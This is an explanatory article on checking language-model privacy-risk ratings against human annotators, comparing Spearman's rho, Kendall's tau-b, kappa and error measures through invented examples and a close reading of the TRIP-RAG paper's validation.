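# Validating a language model as a rater of privacy risk against human annotators using rank correlation

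## What does it mean for a language model to rate privacy risk?

Researchers who study privacy in text often need to score how private a piece of writing is. They use the score to decide which documents to exclude from a dataset, to warn someone before a post goes online, or to check whether an anonymisation tool has worked. These scores used to come from human readers or from indirect measures, such as the success rate of a simulated attack. Increasingly, researchers get them from a large language model and then compare them with scores from a few people.

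*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) gives a post from a mental-health forum as an example of a text that scores 5 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). The post begins, "I have suffered severe anxiety and depression for a very long time." Its writer had a first panic attack at the age of eight and has seen plenty of psychologists, without much benefit. The passage contains no name, place or date, so a reader who cares only about whether a stranger could trace the writer might well give it a 1.

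### How a model rater works

A model rater is a language model that gives each text a privacy score, an approach often called LLM-as-a-judge. In the simplest setup, researchers write a prompt containing the text, a short definition of "private" and a scale, and the model returns a number. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) tried two such prompts on 13 models. The shorter one asked for any number between 1 and 5, with no explanation. The longer one described each point on the scale and told the model to write out its reasons before the rating, so that the reasoning could inform the number. They ran every text through every model five times, discarded answers from which they could not extract a score, and averaged the rest, so a text rated 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4 would score 3.4.

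Runs differ because a language model normally picks its words at random from a set of likely continuations. Averaging the runs reduces that variation, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. If a model treats every mention of illness as extremely private, the average of five runs will contain the same error.

A small model trained to reproduce a large model's scores can also rate privacy risk. Loiseau and colleagues had Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, score about 200,000 texts, then trained models of at most about 150 million parameters to reproduce those scores. A small model is cheap and can run on the researchers' own machines. Running it locally matters more here than in most fields, because sending a text to an outside company's model to find out whether it is private discloses it to that company.

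The most obvious reason to use a language model as a rater is cost. Meisenbacher and colleagues paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings, or about 15 pence each, while their 16,250 model ratings cost under $20, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. At the human price, rating each of Loiseau's 200,000 texts just once would cost £30,000, and one rating per text is not much evidence.

Cheap scoring also makes it practical to compare anonymisation methods. Loiseau and colleagues scored 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which experts had marked the identifying details, before and after masking. The mean score was 3.25 for the originals, 2.91 when only the direct identifiers (names, passport numbers) were masked, and 1.39 when all the marked details were masked. A developer could run the same comparison on every new version of a tool, which would be too expensive with human readers.

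### Three things that go by the name of privacy risk

The disagreement over the forum post comes from the word "private", which covers at least three different properties.

A language model can rate a text's privacy sensitivity, meaning how private people consider its content to be. Texts about depression, debts or affairs rank high, and a text about a late parcel ranks low. A model can also rate identifiability, meaning how easily someone could trace the text to a particular person. A direct identifier, such as a full name or phone number, can be enough on its own, while indirect identifiers can single someone out in combination. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, cites the finding that zip code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. It counts a person as re-identified if an attacking model recovers a direct identifier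 from the cleaned text, or if the indirect identifiers it recovers fit fewer than five people in the United States. The paper objects to the usual practice of grading a tool by the share of identifiers it removes. A tool can earn a high grade by deleting gender and a populous home state from every text, yet leave in birth dates, which narrow down a person's identity much further.

The remaining property is whether a disclosure fits its setting. This idea comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, where the norms of a social setting such as healthcare or education determine what is appropriate. Describing a flow takes five parameters:

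- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it passes (in confidence, with consent, by legal compulsion, for sale)

On this account, a patient who tells a doctor about a diagnosis in confidence loses no privacy, however sensitive the diagnosis. If the doctor passes it to the patient's employer, the type of information and the subject stay the same, but the disclosure breaks the norm. Nissenbaum insists that all five parameters be specified and warns that people interpret incomplete descriptions differently.

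Experiments support separating sensitivity from fit. Martin and Nissenbaum (2016), in *Measuring Privacy*, showed 569 respondents short scenarios that varied who received a piece of information and for what use. Both strongly affected whether sharing "sensitive" information met people's expectations. Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, asked language models about sensitivity and fit separately. For ten types of information presented without any setting, GPT-4's sensitivity ratings correlated with people's at 0.86. For 98 one-sentence scenarios that named a collector and a purpose, the correlation was 0.47. It rose to 0.76 when the researchers expanded the scenarios into short stories, so the lower figure may partly reflect how little information the single sentences gave the model. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence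 about current ones. Still, the results suggest that a model's success at rating sensitivity should not be taken as evidence that it can judge fit.

The forum post shows how much the three can differ. It ranks well above an invented complaint about a late parcel, signed with the customer's full name and address, on sensitivity, but below it on identifiability. Fit can't be rated until someone supplies the missing parameters. The post is unobjectionable on a support forum where its author chose to put it, but a moderator who forwards it to the author's employer, with the author's account details, commits a serious breach. The post's wording is identical in both cases, so a rater that sees only the words can't tell them apart.

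Human raters face the same ambiguity and resolve it differently. One participant in the survey by Meisenbacher and colleagues wrote, "If you cannot identify the person, I always chose harmless." Another wrote that "mental health seemed more private to me" and that reviews and public posts seemed less private. These two would rank the post and the complaint in opposite orders, and neither misread the instructions, since the written scale includes both identifiers and sensitive information. The reasons the models gave nearly always combined sensitivity and identifiability. A single score therefore mixes the two in unknown proportions, so a 3 can mean a mild secret with a name attached or a serious secret with no name.

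Attempts to account for the setting have varied in quality. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine studies that applied contextual integrity to language models and judged that eight had replaced its definition of privacy with something narrower, such as the leakage of sensitive data or compliance with a statute. A cleaner design is to ask separate questions. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges*, showed participants a full scenario and a model's response, then asked how sensitive the information was, whether the response respected privacy norms, and whether it respected their own preferences. Participants still disagreed when, for example, a drafted email included a temporary password in plain text, which two found acceptable and the others did not.

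### Is there a truth to check against?

Human judgement is the standard for sensitivity because a text is as sensitive as people consider it to be, so no measurement could show that everyone is wrong about how private a diagnosis is. Researchers therefore recruit an annotator panel, whose ratings they will compare with the model's, and usually average the panel's ratings of each text to get the panel mean. Wu and colleagues distinguish tasks with an objective answer, where raters should agree, from preference-sensitive tasks, where ratings are expected to vary. Rating sensitivity is a preference-sensitive task. A panel mean of 3 may come from three people who all chose 3 or from three who chose 1, 3 and 5, and a different panel could have a different mean without either panel being wrong.

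The ratings are also ordinal, so their order has meaning but the steps between them need not be equal. A rating of 4 means more private than a rating of 2, but not twice as private, and people may see the step from 1 to 2 as smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Anyone who averages a panel's ratings treats the steps as equal for convenience.

Identifiability is another matter, since one can in principle count. Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, define k as the number of people in the world who match everything a text discloses about its author. A k of 1 means the description fits one person. Their method, BRANCH, has a language model estimate k in steps. The model picks out the disclosures that statistics could cover, puts them in a convenient order, and decides which depend on which (the result is a Bayesian network, a map of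 conditional probabilities). It then turns each link into a question of the kind a census might answer, estimates the answers from what it learned in training, and multiplies:

k = n × P(all disclosed attributes together)

where n is the size of the starting population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman writes that she lives in a town of 80,000, works in tech, is on maternity leave and owns her home. If 5% of residents work in tech, 2% of those are on maternity leave and 60% of the town owns property, k is 80,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 48.

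Dependencies between attributes affect the estimate of k. Zheng and colleagues describe a post by a 26-year-old from Italy who is autistic and has social anxiety. A model that reasoned step by step without the network used the general population's 10% rate of social anxiety, but the rate among autistic people is about 50%. This error makes k five times too small.

To provide reference values for testing the method, annotators worked out k by hand for 220 documents, using published statistics. On 100 groups whose true size was on record, the same procedure was off by 22% on average, about the margin of error in the census. BRANCH, running on OpenAI's o3-mini, came within a factor of five of the reference value for 72.61% of the test documents, compared with 59.13% for the same model using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A factor of five is a meaningful threshold because the reference values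 range from 1 to 56 million and errors can be far larger. For one document with a k of 1, o3-mini without BRANCH answered 2.5 million.

So k is a firmer check on model scores than opinion, but less firm than a headcount, because the reference values are themselves estimates. A k of 1 means that someone who already knew the relevant facts about the author could name them, not that any stranger could. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (Li, Yu and Hirschberg, 2026), which presents a cheaper version, adds that its estimates are tied to real population statistics only through the model's memory of them, and that treating attributes as independent often makes k too low. The value of k also doesn't reflect sensitivity. A great many people have had anxiety and depression since childhood, so the forum post would get a large k and count as low risk, while the model rater gave it a 5, and both numbers can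 be right.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far repeated or independent ratings of the same text agree, and validity is how far a score measures what it is said to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, which ties reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A program that counted the names in a text would be perfectly reliable, because it would return the same figure every time, but it would be close to useless as a measure of sensitivity, since it would give the forum post a zero.

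Language models are often very consistent, which makes it easy to mistake consistency for validity. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports five annotation runs by one model whose agreement was between 0.994 and 0.996 on a coefficient with a maximum of 1, but does not treat this as evidence that the annotations are valid. In its example, a prompt asks whether a text mentions AI safety, and the answers may be stable without measuring how worried the author is.

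The usual evidence for validity is a correlation with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that this covers only convergent validity, which is agreement with another measure of the same thing, and that it presupposes a sound human measure. It does not test discriminant validity, which concerns whether the score also responds to things it should ignore. When Loiseau and colleagues blacked out 30% of the words in the court judgments at random, the mean privacy score rose from 3.25 to 3.56. Deleting words cannot add private information to a document, so the rise is hard to explain unless the rater partly responds to something else, perhaps the look of a redacted file. Loiseau and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that the rater responds to what is masked and not merely to the presence of masks.

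Some correlations provide almost no evidence of validity. Li and colleagues found that texts with more personal identifiers received lower estimates of k (a correlation of −0.40). They rightly call this a sanity check, because their method computes k from the disclosures it detects, which makes a negative correlation almost inevitable.

### What the scores are for

How much validity a rater needs depends on how people use its scores. A team that can read only 500 of 100,000 documents needs only the ranking, so that it can read the most private ones first. For a writing assistant that warns users about any message rated 3 or above, the level of the score matters too. Someone comparing two anonymisation tools needs the average score for each, or the difference between the averages.

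A rater can suit one of these purposes but not another. In the invented figures below, rater A scores every text one point above the panel mean, while rater B scores every text near the middle of the scale.

| Text | Panel mean | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant review | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Work email | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Legal question | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Mental-health post | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
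| Average | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

With a threshold of 3, the panel would flag two texts, rater A three and rater B one. Rater B's average rating almost exactly matches the panel's. But if a tool rewrote the mental-health post to be as harmless as the restaurant review, rater B's rating would fall by only 0.7, compared with 2.8 for the panel. Rater A's rating would fall by the same amount as the panel's, even though its rating of every text is wrong. Both raters put the four texts in the same order as the panel, so both would get a perfect 1 on Spearman's ρ, the correlation between two sets of ranks.

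## Why compare ranks instead of labels?

Rank correlation gives a perfect result to a rater who scores every text one point too high. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the ratings will be used. To show how the measures differ, this invented example applies them all to the same ratings, in which a panel and two models score eight texts from 1 to 5.

| Text | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
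| Panel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Model A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Model A rates every text one point higher than the panel does, so their labels never match. Model B matches the panel on four texts and is off by one point on the other four, too high on two and too low on two.

### How Spearman's ρ works

Spearman's ρ builds on the more familiar Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. For each text, take the distance of each rater's score from that rater's own average, and multiply the two distances. The sum of these products, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, is r:

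r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

ρ is calculated by applying the same formula to ranks instead of scores. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Texts with equal scores each get the average of the positions they occupy. The panel's two 1s occupy positions 1 and 2, so both get rank 1.5. The panel's full list of ranks is 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5, 7.5, 7.5. Model A's scores produce the same list, so its ρ is 1.00.

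Model B's ranks are 1.5, 3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5, 5.5, 7.5. The average rank is 4.5 for both raters. The products of the two raters' differences from 4.5 add up to 32, and the squared differences add up to 40 for each rater. So ρ is 32/40, or 0.80.

Many textbooks give a shortcut instead, where d is the difference between a text's two ranks and n is the number of texts:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

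For model B, four texts have a difference of 2, so Σd² is 16 and the shortcut gives 1 − 96/504, or 0.81. The shortcut is exact only when there are no ties, and ratings from 1 to 5 nearly always contain ties. An error of 0.01 is harmless, but the error can be very large when most texts share a rating.

Kendall's tau-b is another rank correlation, and it works on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if both raters place the same text higher, and discordant if they place different texts higher. Tau-b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by a term that allows for ties:

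tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that each rater ties. Eight texts make 28 pairs. The panel ties four of them and model B ties a different four, which leaves 20 pairs that neither ties. Model B puts 18 of these in the panel's order and reverses the other two, so its tau-b is 16/24, or 0.67. Model A's tau-b is 1.00.

Model B therefore has a ρ of 0.80 and a tau-b of 0.67 on the same ratings, so a reader comparing two papers needs to know which coefficient each uses. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) plots 13 studies' correlations between model judges and experts on one chart. They range from 0.40 to 0.94, but ten are Pearson's and three are Spearman's.

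### How the agreement measures work

Exact agreement is the share of texts that get the same label from both raters. It is 0% for model A and 50% for model B. Adjacent agreement also accepts scores within one point of each other, and it is 100% for both models. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), a study of essay scoring, reports both measures. Adjacent agreement is very lenient on a five-point scale. A rater that answered 3 every time would reach 75% on these eight texts.

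Some matches happen by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that would arise if each rater handed out its usual mix of labels at random:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The panel and model B each use the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, so they would match on 25% of the texts by chance. They actually match on 50%, so model B's kappa is (0.50 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 0.33. Model A would match the panel on 19% of the texts by chance but matches on none, so its kappa is −0.23.

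Plain kappa counts an error of one point as heavily as an error of four. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes two common schemes: linear weights, under which the penalty grows in step with the distance, and quadratic weights, which penalise distant labels more strongly. The quadratic version has a simple form:

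weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference under random pairing)

Model A is always one point out, so its average squared difference from the human labels is 1. Pairing its labels with the human labels at random would give an average of 3.5, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. For model B, the two averages are 0.5 and 2.5, so its weighted kappa is 0.80. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* repeats a convention from automated essay scoring that values above 0.70 are acceptable. Model A meets that standard even though none of its labels are correct.

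Krippendorff's α is calculated as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that α works for any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. Its ordinal version measures the distance between two labels by how many ratings fall between them, so it doesn't assume that the steps between labels are equal. Ordinal α is 0.71 for model A and 0.81 for model B. Model B's α differs slightly from its weighted kappa because α corrects for small samples.

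These properties make α a good measure of how much the annotators agree with one another, since few panels have every person rate every text. It is a poor test of a model added to the panel. Ten people and a model form 55 pairs of raters, 45 of which contain only people, so α would stay high even if the model were useless.

Two simpler figures describe the size and direction of the errors. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between the model's score and the panel's, and bias is the average difference with the sign kept. *SAGE* (2026), a study of grant review, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which tests model judges against human ratings, report them alongside correlations. Model A has a mean absolute error of 1.0 and a bias of +1.0. Model B has a mean absolute error of 0.5 and no bias.

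The choice of measure can change which model scores best. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and five models rate the themes in 70 machine-written summaries of survey comments on a three-point scale. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had the highest kappa with the human ratings (0.44) but tied for the lowest exact agreement (76%). Llama 3.3 had the highest ρ (0.63) and tied for the highest exact agreement (79%), but its kappa was only 0.39. These models are old and the gaps are small enough to be noise, but a researcher who calculated all the measures and published only one could have named either model the best.

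### The case for ranks

People usually find it easier to say which of two texts is more private than to say by how much. Suppose they see the step from 3 to 4 as three times as large as the other steps, so a 4 should count as 6. Recoding the panel's two 4s as 6s lowers model A's Pearson correlation from 1.00 to 0.96, even though nobody has changed their mind about any text. Model A's ρ stays at 1.00 because the order is the same.

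Averaging the panel's ratings weakens this protection. Suppose three people rate one text 2, 2 and 5, and another 3, 3 and 4. The means are 3.0 and 3.3, so the second text ranks higher. If a 5 should count as 7, the first text's mean rises to 3.7 and the order flips. Ranking texts by their mean ratings therefore still assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. Ranking by the median avoids this assumption if the panel has an odd number of members.

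Raters also use the same scale differently. One annotator may reserve 5 for medical secrets while another gives it to any text containing a surname, but they can still rank the texts similarly. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) prefer rank correlation for this reason. They argue that reliability indices assume interchangeable raters with a common scale, and that a machine and a human panel don't meet this assumption.

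A consistent offset is also easy to correct. Subtracting one point from each of model A's scores makes them match the panel's on all eight texts. No such correction works for model B, because it gives a 1 both to a text that the panel rates 1 and to a text that the panel rates 2. In this sense, ρ describes how good the scores could become after the scale is adjusted, while the agreement measures describe the scores as they are. Choosing the adjustment requires some human ratings, and testing it fairly requires texts that weren't used to choose it.

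Model scores and human labels often take different forms, too. An annotator has to pick one label, but a model's average over several runs can fall between two. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025), a guide to getting word ratings from language models, recommends a finer method when the probability of each possible answer is available, which is to average the answers weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a 10% probability to the answer 3, 50% to 4 and 40% to 5, its score is 4.3.

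Exact agreement and ordinary kappa require labels, so scores like these have to be rounded first, and rounding is arbitrary near the boundaries. Scores of 3.4 and 3.6 become different labels, while 2.6 and 3.4 become the same one. *SAGE* rounds its scores only for kappa and uses the original values for ρ, mean absolute error and bias. Rank correlation avoids rounding, but it is slightly lower when a model separates texts that the panel ties. If a model gives eight different scores that never contradict the panel's order, its ρ is 0.98 and its tau-b is 0.93 because of those ties.

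Finally, many uses need only the order, such as choosing which documents to read first. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning in German law, reports rank correlation because people will use the benchmark to rank AI systems.

### What ρ leaves out

Suppose an organisation removes every text that scores 3 or more from a dataset. It should remove texts 5 to 8, according to the panel's scores. Model A, with its perfect ρ, would also remove texts 3 and 4, which the panel considers fairly harmless. Model B, with a ρ of only 0.80, would remove exactly the right texts, because none of its scoring errors moves a text across the cutoff.

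Squeezing the scale also leaves ρ unchanged, as does any other change that preserves the order of the scores. Conde and colleagues warn that a model without example ratings in its prompt may squeeze its estimates into too narrow a range, between 2 and 4. Suppose model C does this evenly and gives the eight texts scores of 2, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 3.5 and 3.5. Its ρ is 1.00, and it even makes the right decision on every text when the cutoff is 3. But its scores lie half as far apart as the panel's, so it would show only half the true effect of an anonymisation tool.

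The concordance correlation coefficient does change when scores are squeezed this way. James describes it as Pearson's correlation combined with a penalty for differences in mean and scale. It has the same form as quadratic weighted kappa but takes unrounded scores, and its value for model C is 0.77.

A model D gives scores of 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 4. It swaps the scores of texts 4 and 5 and gets the rest right. It makes fewer errors, but they are in a worse place because the two texts lie on either side of the cutoff.

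| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Exact agreement | 0% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bias | +1.00 | 0.00 | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Errors when removing texts rated 3 or more | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
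| Errors when removing texts rated 4 or more | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Model D beats model B on ρ, tau-b, exact agreement, weighted kappa and mean absolute error, but with a cutoff of 3 it wrongly removes one text and wrongly keeps another. Switching from correlation to agreement would not have revealed this problem, because every measure in the upper rows averages over the whole scale, while the decision depends only on which side of the cutoff each rating falls. Moving the cutoff to 4 reverses the result: model D makes no errors and model B makes two.

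*Dear Algo* (2026), a study of search and recommendation, holds that a validation of a model judge applies to the whole combination of model, version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold. On this view, a team that validated its privacy rater at a cutoff of 3 has to check it again before using a cutoff of 4. This takes little work if the team has kept the human ratings, since it only needs to count the errors again.

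### High agreement with no ability to rank

High agreement can also make a poor rater look good. Suppose the panel gives 18 of 20 texts a rating of 1 and the other two a rating of 4, and a model rates every text 1. Exact agreement is 90% and the mean absolute error is only 0.3, but the model has missed both of the private texts it was meant to find.

Chance agreement is also 90% here, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.90) = 0, meaning the model agrees with the panel no more than chance would predict. Spearman's ρ is undefined because the model's ranks are all equal, so every distance from their average is zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The shortcut formula still gives 0.86, using ranks of 10.5 for all the model's ratings and panel ranks of 9.5 for the harmless texts and 19.5 for the private ones. Someone who typed the shortcut into a spreadsheet would report a strong correlation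 for a model that gives every text the same rating regardless of content.

Chance also affects agreement in real comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges and found that raw exact agreement overstated their ability to tell good answers from bad by tens of percentage points. It recommends correcting for chance by default.

The correction makes kappa sensitive to the mix of labels, so values from different datasets are harder to compare. Suppose a model sorts 20 texts into private and harmless, missing one private text and wrongly flagging one harmless text. Agreement is 90%. If ten of the texts are private, kappa is 0.80, but if only two are private, it is 0.44. James notes that kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when one label dominates, and mentions Gwet's AC1 and AC2, whose estimates of chance agreement tend to be more stable. Part of the drop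 in kappa is justified, though, because the model found nine of the ten private texts in the first case but only one of the two in the second.

A low average error doesn't guarantee that a rater orders the texts correctly either. On the original eight texts, a rater that always answered 2.5 would have no bias and a mean absolute error of 1.0, but its answers would contain no information about the texts. Model A has the same mean absolute error and orders the texts perfectly.

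*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) compared model and human marks on 55 essay scripts. Without example essays, the models marked too harshly. Showing them examples to anchor the scale brought their marks much closer to the distribution of human marks, but rank agreement was absent both with and without the examples. With only a marking scheme, GPT-5.2 had a ρ of 0.006 (95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.26). A researcher who looked only at the average error would have concluded that the examples had fixed the models. The lack of rank agreement may not be entirely due to the models, because the human markers also ranked the essays very inconsistently, which left little stable order for a model to reproduce.

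### Does a high correlation hide poor agreement in practice?

Invented examples show what could go wrong but not how often it does. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to find out. In that study, 54 language models judged whether answers from question-answering systems matched a reference answer, scoring each one 0, 0.5 or 1. Three people rated each of the 1,994 answers in the same way.

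Each model had to pass two tests, the first of which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of the three human ratings. 36 models passed it. Han and colleagues used Pearson's r for this test instead of Spearman's ρ, although adding a constant to all of a model's ratings changes neither coefficient.

The remaining test used Cohen's kappa. Han and colleagues calculated kappa between each model and each of the three people, then compared the model's average with the average between the people, which was 0.801. A model passed unless its average was more than one standard deviation below the human average. Of the 36 models, 27 passed. Of these, 23 were within one standard deviation of the human average, and four were more than one standard deviation above it, so those four agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether those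 four were more reliable than a single person or had smoothed over reasonable disagreements.

The figure of 27 depends on the chosen limit. Han and colleagues report that 18 models would pass if the limit were half a standard deviation, and 33 if it were 1.96 standard deviations. The standard deviation is also uncertain because it comes from only three numbers, one kappa for each pair of people.

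Han and colleagues conclude that correlation alone is insufficient for evaluating a judge, but their results support this less strongly than it first appears. Of the 36 models that passed on correlation, the nine that failed on kappa had the lowest correlations, from 0.800 to 0.823. The others all had correlations of at least 0.826, so raising the required correlation to 0.825 would have selected those same 27 models without kappa.

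So the experiment found no model like model A, with an excellent correlation and poor labels. The paper illustrates that case with a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points too low and has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. One likely reason no real judge behaved this way is that the judges had only three possible ratings and a reference answer to check against, which left little room for a consistent offset. Privacy ratings leave more room because they have five levels and no reference answer. On a five-point scale, the model judge used by Ozturk Birim and colleagues scored about one point lower on average than the human experts.

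### Which measure suits which use

The three uses of privacy scores require different measures. Spearman's ρ or Kendall's tau-b is suitable for finding the most private texts first, but both give as much weight to a swap among harmless texts as to a swap at the top of the list. A team with limited reading time should also count how many of the panel's most private texts the model places in its own top group. If the team could read only two of the eight texts, the panel would choose texts 7 and 8. Model B would choose texts 6 and 8, missing half of the panel's selection despite a ρ of 0.80.

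A warning or removal rule calls for comparing yes-or-no decisions, made by applying the actual cutoff to both sets of ratings. *BenGER* does this for pass-fail decisions in German grading, and reports Cohen's kappa separately because a high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the threshold. The raw counts of missed private texts and needless removals are also worth reporting, because kappa combines them into one number, and missing a medical history usually does more harm than removing a harmless restaurant review.

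When the scores feed into an average, such as the mean privacy of a dataset, bias is the figure to report, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But a small bias doesn't guarantee that the difference between two averages is accurate. A constant offset cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other, but if the model's scores span a narrower range than people's, it will understate the difference. A direct check is to have people rate a sample of texts before and after anonymisation and compare the drop in their scores with the drop in the model's.

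For choosing the best of several anonymisation tools, the ranking of the tools matters, not the ranking of the texts. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for systems that produce charts, assesses agreement on individual judgments and on system rankings separately. It uses weighted kappa or Krippendorff's α for individual judgments, a measure of absolute agreement for task scores, and Kendall's tau-b for the final ranking of systems. The same design would work for anonymisation tools, but Kendall's tau-b needs cautious interpretation when there are few tools. Four tools form only six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers it from 1.00 to 0.67.

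## What do the small validation checks in privacy papers show?

Most privacy papers that use a model rater make it one part of something larger, such as an anonymisation tool or a benchmark that counts leaks. The researchers compare its ratings with those of a few people, report one or two numbers in an appendix, and rely on its scores for the rest of the paper. The comparison is stronger evidence for those scores if the people rated the same thing, in the same kind of text, that the model is later used to rate.

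*Not All Entities are Created Equal* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a ρ above 0.9 on each of two datasets. The paper gives enough detail to trace the score from the annotators' instructions to the final decision, so it is a good case to examine closely.

### How TRIP-RAG uses a privacy score

The TRIP-RAG system anonymises documents for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model looks up documents in a knowledge base before it answers. Organisations often keep the knowledge base on a cloud service, where names and medical details can leak. Masking every name, age, place and drug would protect people but remove much of what makes the documents useful, so TRIP-RAG masks only some of these entities.

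An extraction tool first lists the entities in a text. A privacy scorer, f, then rates the whole text twice, once as written and once with a single entity replaced by a vague phrase such as "a certain age". The drop in the score is that entity's privacy risk:

privacy risk = f(original text) − f(text with the entity masked)

Two other scores estimate what masking would cost. Topical relevance is how closely the entity matches the subject of the text, and knowledge divergence is how much the text's meaning shifts without it. TRIP-RAG combines all three:

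priority = privacy risk − 0.5 × topical relevance − 0.4 × knowledge divergence

It masks every entity whose priority is above a threshold, which is 0.0526 for the medical dataset and 0.2675 for the email dataset.

The scorer is DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model that Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on human ratings. A high correlation with the annotators who gave those ratings shows that the model learned to imitate them. This is a weaker result than agreement between a prompted model and people whose ratings it has never seen.

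### What the annotators did

The medical dataset, ChatDoctor, contains over 100,000 conversations between doctors and patients. The email dataset, EnronQA, contains 70,000 questions and answers based on emails from the energy company Enron. Zhu and colleagues sampled 200 snippets rich in entities from each. Two researchers in natural language processing rated them independently, after training on the definition of personal data in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. They used this rubric:

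| Level | Score | Criterion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 to 1.0 | Pinpoints a specific person directly | Real name, phone number, exact home address |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.7 | Moderate risk alone, but may allow inferences in context | Real age, biometric characteristics |
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | Personal, but shared by many people or hard to link to anyone | California, a diagnosis, a major business decision |
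| 0 | 0.0 to 0.1 | General vocabulary | Insulin, common symptoms |

Spearman's ρ between the model's scores and the human ratings was 0.9139 for ChatDoctor and 0.9085 for EnronQA. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the scorer is "fundamentally consistent with human judgment standards".

Zhu and colleagues also measured how many labels the scorer needs. They trained it on nine sample sizes from 2 to 200 and compared each version's scores with human ratings. The correlation was nearly 0.8 with 128 labelled samples and 0.9160 with 200, which suggests that a few dozen labels are too few for a similar scorer. But the jump between the last two sizes is large, and they report no repeated training runs, so some of it may be due to chance.

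### What the paper leaves out

Zhu and colleagues trained the two annotators to apply consistent standards but don't report how well the two agreed with each other. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the training worked or whether 0.91 is close to what another trained person would achieve.

They also don't explain how they combined the two sets of ratings. They may have averaged them, had the annotators settle their differences in discussion, or used only one annotator's ratings. Each method would produce different reference scores, and so a different ρ.

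Zhu and colleagues also don't say how many "manually annotated test samples" they used for the learning curve. The only annotated texts they describe are the 200 from each dataset, which they present as training data, and the largest training run used 200 samples. Either the annotators rated more texts than the paper mentions, or the scorer was tested partly on its training texts, which would inflate the result. The final figure of 0.9160 doesn't show which is true, because it matches neither dataset's ρ and Zhu and colleagues don't say which dataset it comes from.

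Finally, they report ρ to four decimal places but give no confidence interval. With two annotators and an unknown number of texts, the later decimals mean very little.

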